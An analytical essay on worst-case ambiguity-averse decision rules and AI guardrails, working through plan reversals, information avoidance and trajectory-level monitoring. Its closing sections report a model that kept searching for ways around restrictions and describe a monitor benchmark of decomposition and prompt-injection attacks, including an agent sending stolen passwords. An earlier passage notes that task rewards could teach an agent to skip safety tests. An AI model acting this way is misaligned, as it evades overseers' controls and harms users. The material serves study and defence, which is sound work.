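Al-Najjar and Weinstein call an agent naive if it makes plans without foreseeing that it will abandon them. A naive agent can pay a fee to reach a choice and end up with something it could have had for free. They call an agent sophisticated if it foresees the reversal and takes it into account.

In the tank example, a sophisticated agent can avoid the reversal by not testing the gauge. It then vents the tank, which causes harm only under R, with probability 1/3. If it runs the test, it knows that it will cool the tank whenever the gauge works, and the worst-case probability of harm is 2/3. An agent following the worst-case rule therefore chooses not to test the gauge, even though the test is free.

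An agent following the rule would even accept extra risk to avoid information. Suppose it can skip the test only by taking a shortcut that adds 0.2 to the probability of harm under every theory. The total is about 0.53, which is below 0.67, so the agent takes the shortcut. The guardrail with C = 0.4 creates a similar incentive even though it does not look ahead, because it lets an agent vent an untested tank but stops an agent that has tested the gauge. An agent rewarded for finishing its tasks could learn to skip such tests.

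Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd because economists introduced ambiguity to represent a lack of reliable information, and one would expect someone who lacks information to value it at least as much as anyone else. They compare the agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the available data.

A rational person may limit their own later choices, as when a smoker throws away cigarettes or a player in a game makes a binding commitment to influence an opponent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think ambiguity aversion is different from both cases. Reasoning cannot remove the smoker's craving or the player's opponent, but people construct decision rules to help them think, and they can replace a rule if they dislike its results. This applies even more clearly to a guardrail, because its designers choose the rule.

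In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a comment on the critique, Siniscalchi points out that the test in this example would be worthless even to an agent that could bind itself to a plan. Both actions are harmless under Y, so no plan does better by using the result, and the agent loses nothing just by refusing the test. Siniscalchi defends the refusal as a way to secure commitment and suggests a variant in which the information is useful.

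In the tank version of his variant, venting also causes harm under Y, while cooling remains harmless there. Without the test, the worst-case harm is 1 for venting and 2/3 for cooling. With the test, the agent can plan to cool the tank if the gauge is faulty and vent it otherwise. This plan causes harm only under R, so its worst-case harm is 1/3. But after "not Y" the agent faces the same choice as before, and under the rule it again switches to cooling. It therefore cools the tank whatever the test shows, and the worst-case harm stays at 2/3 when the test could have halved it. For a guardrail, this seems more serious than refusing a worthless test, because the agent wastes information that would have made it safer.

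### Who sets the odds, and when

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people make Ellsberg's choices. Outside the laboratory, the person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. If someone really can manipulate the odds, Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider the caution rational, but they would analyse the situation as a game against an opponent.

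They cite experiments by the economist Yoram Halevy. Of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it. This fits the idea that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. But the evidence is about people, and a guardrail's designers use the worst case because it gives them a bound.

Grünwald and Halpern (2008) also use an opponent in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*. They explain reversals by imagining that the agent plays against a bookie, who picks one probability distribution from the set and gains whatever the agent loses. The agent's best strategy depends on when the bookie picks.

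In one version, the bookie picks before anyone sees the observation, which for the tank means fixing b before the test. If the agent plans to vent, every b is equally good for the bookie. Setting b to 0 makes venting disastrous after "not Y", but it also makes "not Y" less likely, so the total stays at 1/3. If the agent plans to cool, the bookie sets b to 2/3. The agent should therefore plan to vent, and it should still vent after the test, because the bookie can no longer change b.

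In the other version, the bookie picks b after seeing the observation. "Not Y" has already happened, so how likely each b made it no longer affects the bookie's choice. If the agent is going to vent, the bookie sets b to 0 and harm is certain. Cooling limits the harm probability to 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern also let the agent choose at random, and here a fair coin lowers the harm probability to 1/2 whatever the bookie does. That is still worse than the original plan's 1/3 and above a threshold of 0.4.

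Grünwald and Halpern prove that this correspondence is general. The plan that the worst-case rule selects at the start is the equilibrium strategy against a bookie who picks early, so neither side could gain by changing strategy alone. Updating every theory and then applying the worst-case rule gives the equilibrium strategy against a bookie who picks late. A reversal therefore occurs when an agent plans for one opponent and then acts as though it faced the other. If the set contains only one distribution, the bookie has no choice to make and the two games are the same. In their analysis, information can hurt the agent because the bookie in the second game also sees the observation and may be able to use it better.

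They add that most real agents don't face a bookie. The games still help a designer see what a guardrail protects against. The 2024 theorem assumes that one theory is true from the start, as in the game where the bookie picks early. But the guardrail searches for the worst theory again after each observation, as if an opponent could choose the theory at that point. This would suit a plant where an attacker can see the test result and then tamper with the equipment. If nothing can change after the test, the original plan to vent protects better by the worst-case standard.

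In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent reverses its plan whatever it observes, and knows in advance that it will. The agent must guess a variable that equals 1 with probability 2/3, after observing a second variable whose relation to the first is completely unknown. Before the observation, the best worst-case plan is always to guess 1, which is wrong a third of the time. After either observation, the agent's updated theories allow every probability from 0 to 1, so under the worst-case rule it guesses by coin toss and is wrong half the time. Statisticians use the term "dilation" for this widening of the range of probabilities.

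Dilation can affect a guardrail at much lower levels of risk. Suppose an action has a 3% probability of harm and C is 4%. A status light on the equipment is wired in one of two ways, each with a prior probability of 1/2. Under the first wiring, the light is on exactly when the action would cause harm, and under the second, it is off exactly when the action would. The guardrail allows the action before checking the light but blocks it afterward, whatever the light shows. If the light is on, the first wiring implies certain harm, and if it is off, the second does. In both cases the theory that implies certain harm has a posterior of only 0.03, but the credible set still includes it because the theorem requires α to be below 0.025 when δ is 5%.

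An averaging rule would stay at 3% throughout and allow the action, since by the law of total probability its estimate cannot rise after every possible observation. Under either wiring, one state of the light means certain harm. The worst-case guardrail blocks in both states, so it never allows that harm, but it also blocks the 97% of cases in which the action is safe. An agent that acts without looking at the light avoids the block.

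### Sunk costs and the conflict of premises

A designer could prevent reversals by making the agent keep to its original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an argument about sunk costs against this solution. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. An agent can pay 3 for a ticket that pays 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it is not yellow, the agent learns this and bets on red or black, with a prize of 10.

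| Plan | Worst-case value at a price of 3 | Worst-case value at a price of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No ticket, then bet on red | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| No ticket, then bet on black | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the ticket, then bet on red | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Buy the ticket, then bet on black | 3.67 | 2.67 |

At a price of 3, the best plan is to buy the ticket and bet on black. At a price of 4, the best plan is to buy nothing and bet on red. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the ticket is worthless and the money spent on it is gone, so the agent has the same information and the same possible winnings whether or not it bought the ticket. An agent that keeps to its plan still bets on black if it bought the ticket and on red if it didn't. Economics courses teach students to ignore sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think an agent should be embarrassed to behave differently in two situations that differ only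 in money already spent.

A small change to the tank example shows the same problem without any money. In the original version, no harm follows under Y, but in the changed version, harm follows under Y whatever the agent does. A plan to vent is now safe only under B, so its worst-case harm probability is 1. A plan to cool is safe only under R, so its harm probability is 2/3 under every theory. The worst-case rule therefore plans to cool in this version and to vent in the original. But once the test has ruled out Y, the two versions are identical, because in both either R or B is real, venting causes harm under R, and cooling causes harm under B.

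This gives a short proof that three attractive premises conflict:

- Ambiguity-sensitive choice: the rule plans to vent if Y is harmless and to cool if Y is harmful, which is the pattern of Ellsberg's choices.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent still ranks its original plan best after "not Y".
- Judging a step only by what can still happen: after "not Y", the ranking of venting and cooling cannot depend on what would have happened under Y. Decision theorists call this consequentialism, a different idea from the moral theory of the same name.

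By the last premise, the ranking after "not Y" must be the same in both versions. But dynamic consistency requires venting to rank first in one and cooling in the other. These requirements cannot both hold, however the rule updates its theories.

An averaging rule avoids the conflict because it cannot make the pair of plans in the first premise. It would plan to vent in the original version only if b were above 1/3, and to cool in the other only if b were below 1/3. The rule respects Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's choices violate. The principle says that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should make no difference to which is better. Siniscalchi notes that the principle is equivalent to the other two premises together, and describes the three-way conflict as a folk theorem, a result that specialists know well but don't attribute to anyone.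 A theory can keep any two of the premises in full, or weaken some of them and keep part of each.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein would give up ambiguity-sensitive choice. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), an essay in the same journal issue, agrees with their criticism but recommends aiming for robustness and accepts violations of the usual consistency conditions. In a *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that the standard Bayesian methods they prefer don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them. In the tank example, an averaging rule is consistent whatever b it starts with, but its choice between venting and cooling depends entirely on whether b is above or below 1/3, and nobody has evidence either way.

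The 2024 guardrail is sensitive to ambiguity and judges each step by what can still happen, so it is not dynamically consistent. Its 2026 successor uses a single posterior estimate, so it is not sensitive to ambiguity. A guardrail that honoured its earlier approvals could not judge each step only by what can still happen. In the tank example, it would have to allow venting after "not Y", even though harm is certain under one credible theory. The reason for allowing it would be a gauge fault that the test has already ruled out.

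## Three defences of ambiguity aversion over time

An agent cannot be fully ambiguity-sensitive and dynamically consistent while judging each step only by what can still happen. Keeping ambiguity aversion therefore means giving something up. The agent could expect its own reversals and plan around them, it could let its original plan shape its later judgements, or its designers could choose a set of theories that never produces a reversal.

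The storage tank example shows the drawback of each answer. Venting causes harm only under R (the reaction, with a known probability of 1/3), and cooling only under B (the blocked pipe, with an unknown probability b of up to 2/3). Under the worst-case rule, the initial plan is to vent, but the choice changes to cooling once a test has ruled out Y (the faulty gauge).

### Planning around the reversal

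Siniscalchi treats the reversal as a fact about the agent and asks how the agent should cope with it. He accepts that a rational choice is one the person doesn't regret on reflection, but he has the agent reflect first. It can take as long as it wants to reconsider both the preferences it has before the test and those it will have afterward. If it still holds them all, it has nothing left to be embarrassed about, and critics can't fault how it copes merely by pointing out that it is inconsistent.

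He defends consistent planning, a method the economist Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s. In Strotz's words, the agent chooses "the best plan among those [s]he will actually follow". It finds that plan by working backwards from its last decision. The sophisticated agent therefore skips the gauge test. A plan to test and then vent would be just as safe as venting an untested tank, but the agent knows it would not carry out that plan.

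Several economists call this behaviour aversion to information, but Siniscalchi thinks the name is wrong. Taking the test gives the agent information, but it also means the agent will decide later, using the preferences it has then. He compares the agent to someone who chooses an even chance of 10 or nothing over a certain 2. This person need not enjoy risk, because the gamble also pays more on average. To find out whether an agent dislikes information, we would have to let it commit in advance to any complete plan, with or without the test. Information could then never make it worse off, because it could commit to a plan that ignores the result.

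An agent that plans this way does not refuse every test. Siniscalchi mentions a four-state example in which information keeps part of its value, and changing the tank example has the same effect. Suppose that b is at most 1/2 and that venting or cooling a sound tank also causes harm. The agent can now leave the tank alone, which is harmless if the gauge is faulty but otherwise certain to cause a burst.

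| Plan | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|
| Skip the test and cool (the best plan without a test) | 2/3 |
| Test, leave a sound tank alone, otherwise cool (what the agent would do) | 1/2 |
| Test, leave a sound tank alone, otherwise vent (the best plan with commitment) | 1/3 |

The agent runs the test and gets half of the possible benefit. The other half is the price of being unable to commit.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that an agent can simply replace a rule it dislikes. Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had the chance to do so. If it still prefers cooling after "not Y" once it has reflected, he sees no objective way to count that preference as less legitimate than a smoker's craving. This seems a fair defence of a person, but a much weaker defence of a guardrail, which has no preferences of its own to respect. If a guardrail's rule halves the value of a useful test, its designers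 have a reason to look for another rule.

Consistent planning is also awkward for a system that can only block or allow. Let the threshold C be 0.4 again, and suppose the guardrail in the original tank example predicts its own later verdicts. After "not Y" it would block both venting and cooling, and the tank would burst. Running the test therefore leads to harm under R or B, whose combined probability could be as high as 1. So the guardrail blocks the test and lets the agent vent an untested tank, with a 1/3 probability of harm. Each verdict follows correctly from the next one, but the guardrail has blocked a free safety check because of the verdicts it would give after the result.

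### Robust choice depends on the other options

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Klaus Nehring shares Al-Najjar and Weinstein's dissatisfaction but doubts that the problems ambiguity aversion causes over time prove it irrational. If ambiguity aversion were rational, these problems could just as well show that ambiguity is hard to handle over time.

He starts from unanimity, the rule that one option is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable theory. In the tank example, cooling is better if b is below 1/3 and venting is better if b is above 1/3, so neither is better overall. The test doesn't change this, because it doesn't change the ranking under any theory. Rankings based on unanimity with theory-by-theory updating therefore never reverse, but they don't determine what the agent should do with the tank.

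Nehring proposes robustness as a way to choose between options that unanimity cannot rank. He illustrates it with Pascal's wager. A secular life is worth −10 if God exists and 0 if not, while a religious life is worth 9 if God exists and −1 if not. Religion is the better bet if the probability that God exists is above 5%, but the evidence is so thin that anything from 0 to 10% seems reasonable. Someone in this position might well choose religion for the hope it offers.

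Now suppose there are many jealous gods, each with a separate faith, and a believer who picks the wrong one gets −11. No evidence favours any faith, so the choice among them is in effect random. If there are m faiths and one of the gods exists, a random choice has an expected value of −11 + 20/m. With more than 20 faiths, this is below −10, so a random choice of faith is worse than a secular life whichever god exists, and also if none does. Nehring concludes that a secular life is the robust choice. The argument would not apply if only one faith were available.

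Robustness in Nehring's sense therefore depends on the list of options as well as the option chosen. This violates a standard consistency condition, that removing options nobody would choose should not affect the choice. Nehring thinks the violation is legitimate. He argues that an agent that insists on satisfying the condition anyway ends up ambiguity-averse, which he calls a "semi-rational" response.

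In their rejoinder, Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Truman Bewley, whose unanimity model Nehring builds on, with exposing real weaknesses in the Bayesian method. Nehring notes that their original critique deliberately excluded that model. Their disagreement with Nehring is therefore fairly narrow and concerns what to do when unanimity does not settle the choice. A guardrail constantly faces that problem. It could block an action whenever an available alternative is less harmful under every credible theory, but in the tank example this rule would block nothing. Going beyond unanimity would require information about the agent's other options, which a per-action threshold does not use.

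### Keeping to the approved plan

An agent that can commit to a plan in advance doesn't need to avoid the test. For instance, someone could lock the cooling valve before the agent tests the gauge. A guardrail is well placed to provide this commitment, because it can approve "test the gauge, then vent if it works" as a whole and block any departure from it. In the version of the example where venting a sound tank is harmful and cooling it is not, this would let the agent use the test result and reduce its worst-case harm from 2/3 to 1/3.

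The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, a similar policy without locks. A resolute agent carries out its plan because it adopted the plan, even if it would choose differently when starting afresh. After "not Y", it could agree that the worst case for venting is now 1, and vent anyway. A defender of this policy must explain why the agent should act on a judgement it no longer holds.

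Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, avoid this question by changing the judgement. Their agent still uses Bayes' rule, but it updates only some of its theories, which it selects so that its plan remains best. They describe every rule that works in this way and single out the one that discards the fewest theories. Here is how that rule handles "not Y" when the plan is to vent:

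1. Find the theories under which venting is still the better action. These are the theories with b of at least 1/3.
2. Among these, find the highest harm probability for venting. It is 1/2, at b = 1/3.
3. Keep every theory in the original set under which venting is no more harmful than that, and update it by Bayes' rule. This keeps b between 1/3 and 2/3.

The worst-case harm is now 1/2 for venting and 2/3 for cooling, so the agent vents as planned. If Y led to harm no matter what the agent did, the agent would originally plan to cool, and the same steps would keep the opposite half of the theories.

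| | No harm under Y | Certain harm under Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Vent | Cool |
| Theories kept after "not Y" | b from 1/3 to 2/3 | b from 0 to 1/3 |
| Harm from venting | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Harm from cooling | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 to 1/2 |

Both columns include b = 1/3, so an agent choosing only between venting and cooling could keep just that theory and use it in both versions. Hanany and Klibanoff show that a third option can make this impossible. Suppose the agent can also flush the tank with inert gas, which has a 0.48 probability of causing harm under either R or B. Flushing is not the best plan in either version at the start. But for venting to beat it after "not Y", every theory the agent keeps must have b above about 0.36, and for cooling to beat it, every theory must have b below about 0.31. No theory satisfies both, so the agent's beliefs after the test must depend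 on its earlier plan.

Even this protects the plan only weakly. Before the test, venting has a worst-case harm of 1/3, which is clearly better than the 1/2 for tossing a fair coin between venting and cooling. After the test, venting and the coin toss tie at 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of their kind can always prevent a clear preference from weakening to a tie. Nor can any such rule always preserve the ranking of the options the agent did not choose.

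### What commitment costs a guardrail

Under plan-dependent updating, the tank agent discards every theory with b below 1/3 because those theories count against its plan, whereas the 2024 guardrail discards theories because the evidence counts against them. One of the theories the tank agent discards may be true. If b is 0, venting after the reading "not Y" is certain to cause harm, but the guardrail's highest estimate is 1/2. Its estimates for single steps are therefore no longer upper bounds on the true probability of harm. The bound for the whole plan still holds, since testing and then venting has a harm probability of 1/3 under every theory. A guardrail of this kind can therefore offer a guarantee for the plans it approves, but not for each step.

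Preserving the ranking also doesn't ensure that the planned action passes a threshold. At C = 0.4, the guardrail would still block venting, whose worst-case harm after the update is 1/2. A stricter rule from the same family would keep only the theory b = 2/3, which lowers the worst-case harm to 1/3 and allows venting. But that theory is the most favourable to venting, so it would be strange for a cautious guardrail to rely on it.

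Siniscalchi also objects that dynamic consistency can make an agent's ambiguity depend on what would have happened if the gauge had been faulty, when ambiguity is supposed to reflect the quality of the agent's information. Suppose an earlier inspection showed that b is at most 0.34. If Y is harmless, the agent plans to vent, and after "not Y" it keeps only theories with b between 1/3 and 0.34, so its uncertainty about the odds almost disappears. If Y is harmful whatever the agent does, it plans to cool and keeps every b from 0 to 1/3, so nearly all of the uncertainty remains. The agent has learned exactly the same thing in both cases. Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of dynamic consistency. He is less impressed by Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument about sunk costs, because the money spent only determines which plan is best at the start, and the same conflict arises when the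 cost is zero.

Plan-dependent updating also needs a longer memory. The 2024 guardrail needs only its priors and the evidence so far. To apply Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, it would also need the following:

- The approved plan, including what the agent was to do after each possible observation.
- The alternatives available when it approved the plan, with the harm each would cause under each mechanism. This includes mechanisms that later evidence has ruled out, such as Y.
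- The set of theories it used for the approval, and a record of which observations arrived afterward.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for the calculation in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* and describe them as easy to implement. For the tank, the table of alternatives has two rows and three columns. An agent that can write and run arbitrary code has no such table, and someone would have to decide which alternatives to include.

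The reversal would return if the guardrail restarted between the test and the venting and kept the test result but not the approval. It would then treat "not Y" as its starting point and prefer cooling. Unexpected news creates a related problem, because Hanany and Klibanoff require consistency only for contingencies that the plan covered. If the agent finds a crack in the tank that nobody had considered, the guardrail needs a new plan, and a rule for deciding when news is surprising enough to justify one.

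### Making the set of theories rectangular

Designers could also prevent reversals through their choice of theories. Epstein and Schneider (2002) prove in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that an agent that uses the worst-case rule at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates theory by theory and its set of theories is rectangular. A set is rectangular if any plausible forecast for one stage can be combined with any plausible forecast for the next.

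The tank example has two stages. Let t be the probability that the test shows "not Y", and let p be the probability of R once it has. Each theory gives values for both:

$$t = \frac{1}{3} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + b}$$

Across the set, t and p each range from 1/3 to 1. But a high t always comes with a low p, because their product is the probability of R, which is 1/3 under every theory. The set is not rectangular because no theory in it combines a high t with a high p.

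The smallest rectangular set that contains the original theories includes every combination of t and p between 1/3 and 1. Bastianello and colleagues derive the same set for their panel of climate advisers. Its four corners show what has changed:

| t | p | Probability of R (harm from venting) | Probability of B (harm from cooling) | Probability of Y | In the original set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
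| 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | Yes, b = 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | Yes, b = 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The theory in the last row takes its forecast for the test from b = 2/3, under which the gauge certainly works, and its forecast for what follows the test from b = 0, under which a working gauge means the reaction is certain. Together, these forecasts make the reaction certain from the start. The worst-case harm of venting therefore rises from 1/3 to 1, while that of cooling stays at 2/3.

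Before the test, the agent now plans to cool. After "not Y", the worst-case harm probabilities are still 1 for venting and 2/3 for cooling, so it cools as planned. The reversal has disappeared because the agent has discarded the one probability it knew. An agent that planned around its reversals would have vented the tank without testing it, with a harm probability of 1/3. This agent cools the tank whether or not it runs the test, and its worst-case harm probability under the original theories is 2/3.

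For a guardrail, enlarging the set is safe in one respect, because it can only raise the highest harm estimate. An estimate that was high enough before is still high enough. But at C = 0.4 the guardrail now blocks venting before the test as well as after it, so it avoids stopping the agent halfway through an approved plan only by rejecting the plan at the start.

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback. In their version of the urn, which is equivalent to letting b range only from 1/6 to 1/2, the smallest rectangular set raises the worst-case harm of venting from 1/3 to 5/9 and leaves that of cooling at 1/2. The ranking therefore flips even without extreme ambiguity. They conclude that dynamic consistency may be problematic in some settings.

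Bastianello and colleagues found a starker effect. Suppose cooling also causes harm under Y, so that its harm probability is 2/3 under every original theory, while that of venting is 1/3. In the enlarged set, the worst-case harm probability is 1 for venting and 8/9 for cooling, so the rule chooses cooling. They accept this because the ranking will reverse anyway once the test has ruled out Y, and the enlarged set reflects that in advance. They also quote the opposite view from Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who think that dynamic consistency is compelling only for options that ambiguity does not affect. The example seems to support the second view, because the guardrail rejects an action that has half the probability of harm under every original theory.

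### Recursive evaluation and when it costs nothing

The practical appeal of a rectangular set is that a guardrail can calculate its worst case one stage at a time. Let V(h) be the worst-case harm probability of a plan after history h, and let M(h) be the plausible forecasts for the next observation z. Then

$$V(h) = \max_{m \in M(h)} \sum_z m(z)\, V(h, z)$$

The guardrail works backwards from the end of the plan. For cooling, the worst case is 2/3 after "not Y" and 0 after Y, so cooling's value at the start is the maximum of t × 2/3, which is 2/3 at t = 1. The same calculation gives 1 for venting.

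The method allows M(h) to be any set of forecasts and to change with the history. A designer could therefore keep the 2024 guardrail's α, use it after every possible history to select the theories that supply the next forecast, and combine those forecasts by working backwards. The result would be consistent even though theories leave and re-enter the credible set. The difficulty is that the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

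In some problems the rectangular set adds no new theories. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that moves up or down by one at each step, with a probability of moving up that lies in the same interval each time, whatever happened before. Any forecast for one step is already compatible with any forecast for the next. The same would be true for a guardrail if an agent restarted a series of unrelated servers, each with a failure probability between 1% and 3%. The rectangular set does add theories when the designers know something that connects the stages, as in the tank example, where they know that t × p is 1/3.

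Epstein and Schneider also defend the enlarged set where it does add theories. They distinguish the theories an agent considers possible from the set it uses to make decisions, so nobody has to believe that the reaction is certain. The extra theory is in the set to account for the agent judging the second stage by that stage's own worst case. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the highest figure in the set is no longer an estimate of the probability of harm under any credible theory, although the guardrail's threshold treats it as one.

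### The order in which information arrives

A set is rectangular only relative to a particular sequence of observations. If the agent analysed the gas before testing the gauge, it would first learn whether R is true. The probability of R is 1/3 under every theory, and after "not R" the probability of B can be anything from 0 to 1. The original set already contains every combination of a first-stage forecast and a second-stage forecast, so it is rectangular for this sequence and needs no enlargement. The worst-case harm of venting the same unexamined tank, on the same evidence, is therefore 1/3 if the agent is due to analyse the gas and 1 if it is due to test the gauge.

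The problem is worse for the status light that could be wired in two ways. The smallest rectangular set includes a theory on which both states of the light mean danger, although no wiring could produce that. Including this theory raises the action's worst-case harm, before anyone looks at the light, from 3% under both original theories to 100%. A guardrail with C at 4% would then block the action if the agent is going to check the light, and allow it if the light is covered. Using the rectangular set removes the inconsistency by making the guardrail block the action before the agent checks the light.

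Designers rarely know the order of observations in advance. An agent that searches files or runs diagnostics decides what it will learn next, and each choice would require a different set. The problem is even harder when several agents learn different things. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, start with a game where player 2 is nearly sure what player 1 will do, but allows a small probability ε that player 1 does something else. Before the game, player 2's best plan is to take one of its two actions for certain. Once it is player 2's turn, if ε is above 1/102, player 2 would take that action with a probability of only 1/102 under the worst-case rule.

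A rectangular set removes this reversal, again by changing the original plan. Aryal and Stauber then add a player 3, who has the same beliefs about player 1 but receives different information. If player 3's beliefs about the other two are independent, a set that is rectangular for player 2 is not rectangular for player 3, and player 3 will reverse its plan for some payoffs. Aryal and Stauber see two main solutions, which are to let the players hold different beliefs about the same opponent or to use consistent planning. Guardrails that use a shared set of theories to supervise several agents could face the same choice whenever the agents see different records.

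### Beyond the worst-case rule

Economists have since developed other models of ambiguity aversion. Replying to Al-Najjar and Weinstein in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, Mukerji (2009) argues that many of their criticisms do not apply to the newer models, and that Ellsberg's examples are a poor guide to why a reasonable person might be sensitive to ambiguity. One newer model, the smooth ambiguity model, averages over theories but penalises an option if its value varies widely between them, so no single far-fetched theory can determine the outcome.

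The conflict over time remains in the smooth ambiguity model. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the model needs a condition similar to rectangularity to be dynamically consistent while judging each step only by what can still happen. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the plan-dependent approach to the smooth model and to models based on regret.

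*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) gives a more general condition. It studies any agent that prefers plans with better results in every state and evaluates them one stage at a time. It shows that such an agent must give a plan the same score whether it evaluates the plan all at once or in stages, a condition the paper calls generalised rectangularity. For an agent that averages over theories, this condition reduces to the law of total probability. The paper also proves that the agent's attitude to ambiguity cannot depend on how well off it is, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome must raise the score by exactly that amount.

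Marinacci and colleagues propose their condition as a test for experiments on people, but a designer could apply the same idea to a guardrail before deployment. With the original theories, the plan to test the gauge and then vent scores 1/3 when evaluated all at once. Evaluated in stages, it scores 1, because venting scores 1 after "not Y" and "not Y" has a probability of up to 1. The designer can detect the inconsistency from this mismatch without waiting for a reversal, but can't tell from it which score to trust.

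## The case for judging the whole trajectory

The guardrail had a list of both steps in the storage tank plan before the agent began. An agent that works for hours on an open-ended task provides no such list, and someone who approves its actions one at a time may never see their combined effect. A sequence can be harmful even when no action in it is harmful alone, and a guardrail can detect that harm only if it evaluates the sequence.

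Two medicines, A and B, can be safe separately but dangerous together. An AI agent at a pharmacy might fill repeat prescriptions for both, with a guardrail checking each one. If the guardrail can check only the current prescription, it has to treat every request for B alike, whether or not the patient already takes A. It can either refuse B to everyone or let some patients take both. Changing its threshold for refusal doesn't help, because nothing in the request shows which patients take A.

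OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the same argument from experience. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence still led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. It concluded that monitoring should also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

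The 2024 credible-set guardrail can use the whole history, but designers still have to decide how much of it to give the guardrail, and when.

### Before, during and after the task

A review before the agent starts can prevent every step of a bad plan, but some of the relevant information doesn't exist yet. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms. Before the robot moves, a guardrail can reject a plan that would disturb people during rest hours. It can tell that one room is closed for a clinical procedure only once sensor data arrive, and it can check whether the robot's movements stay within safe limits only while the robot is moving.

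Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single guardrail can certify all of this and propose a separate layer for each stage. They argue that even a single guardrail that ran again whenever new information arrived would still contain the same three stages inside one component. Their argument is therefore mostly about when a guardrail can check something, and it applies however many components do the checking.

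A guardrail that re-reads the history before each action can't undo earlier steps, but it can stop the last one, as in the example of the public link to a confidential file. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can also pause a session and alert the user if the trajectory shows signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If it was a false alarm, the user can let the work continue.

When a guardrail re-reads the full history at every step, the total text it reads grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds the same amount of text, the guardrail reads 20,100 steps' worth over 200 steps, compared with 200 if it reads each step once.

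A review after the task comes too late to prevent the initial harm, but it may limit the damage and prevent a repetition. OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests, then replayed a small set of the tasks in which its model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI evaluated its own system and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. Reviews can also be slow. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

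### The harm window

Most tests of monitors measure whether a monitor detects a harmful trajectory, but not when. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures both. The benchmark, from the University of Oxford, contains about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent that works for a user and has access to tools. It covers decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into parts that look innocent, and prompt injection attacks, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool's output, such as an email.

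In the main set of split requests, the user asks for a task in parts. The task is harmful in 582 transcripts and benign in 583. Another 2,828 transcripts contain injected instructions, which the agent refuses to follow in 947 cases. One language model wrote the agent's side of every transcript and simulated the tool results.

The harm window begins when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends stolen passwords to an outsider. A monitor gets credit if its first alarm comes between those two points. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the agent had sent the passwords. The median window is 10 messages long for split requests and 2 for injected instructions.

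Most of the monitors are language models that read the transcript as it grows and give suspicion scores from 1 to 10. A monitor raises the alarm at the first score that reaches its threshold. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on at most 10% of the benign transcripts. They tested 17 configurations, which differed in how much of the transcript the monitor saw and what it had to judge. The table gives results for four of them, all running on the same model. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

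| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split requests | Harmful split requests caught | First alarm inside the window | AUC, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The current action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Everything so far | The current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Everything so far | The combined intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
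| Passages that another model picks out of the history | Those passages | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

Two of these monitors judge the current action and differ only in whether they also read the history. Reading the history cuts the share of harmful split requests missed from 22% to 6%, which is the study's most direct support for judging actions in the context of a trajectory. But the monitor without the history still catches 78%. In many of the transcripts, the agent does something concretely harmful well before it reaches the final goal, and a check on single actions can detect this. The benchmark is therefore only a partial test of plans in which every step looks innocent.

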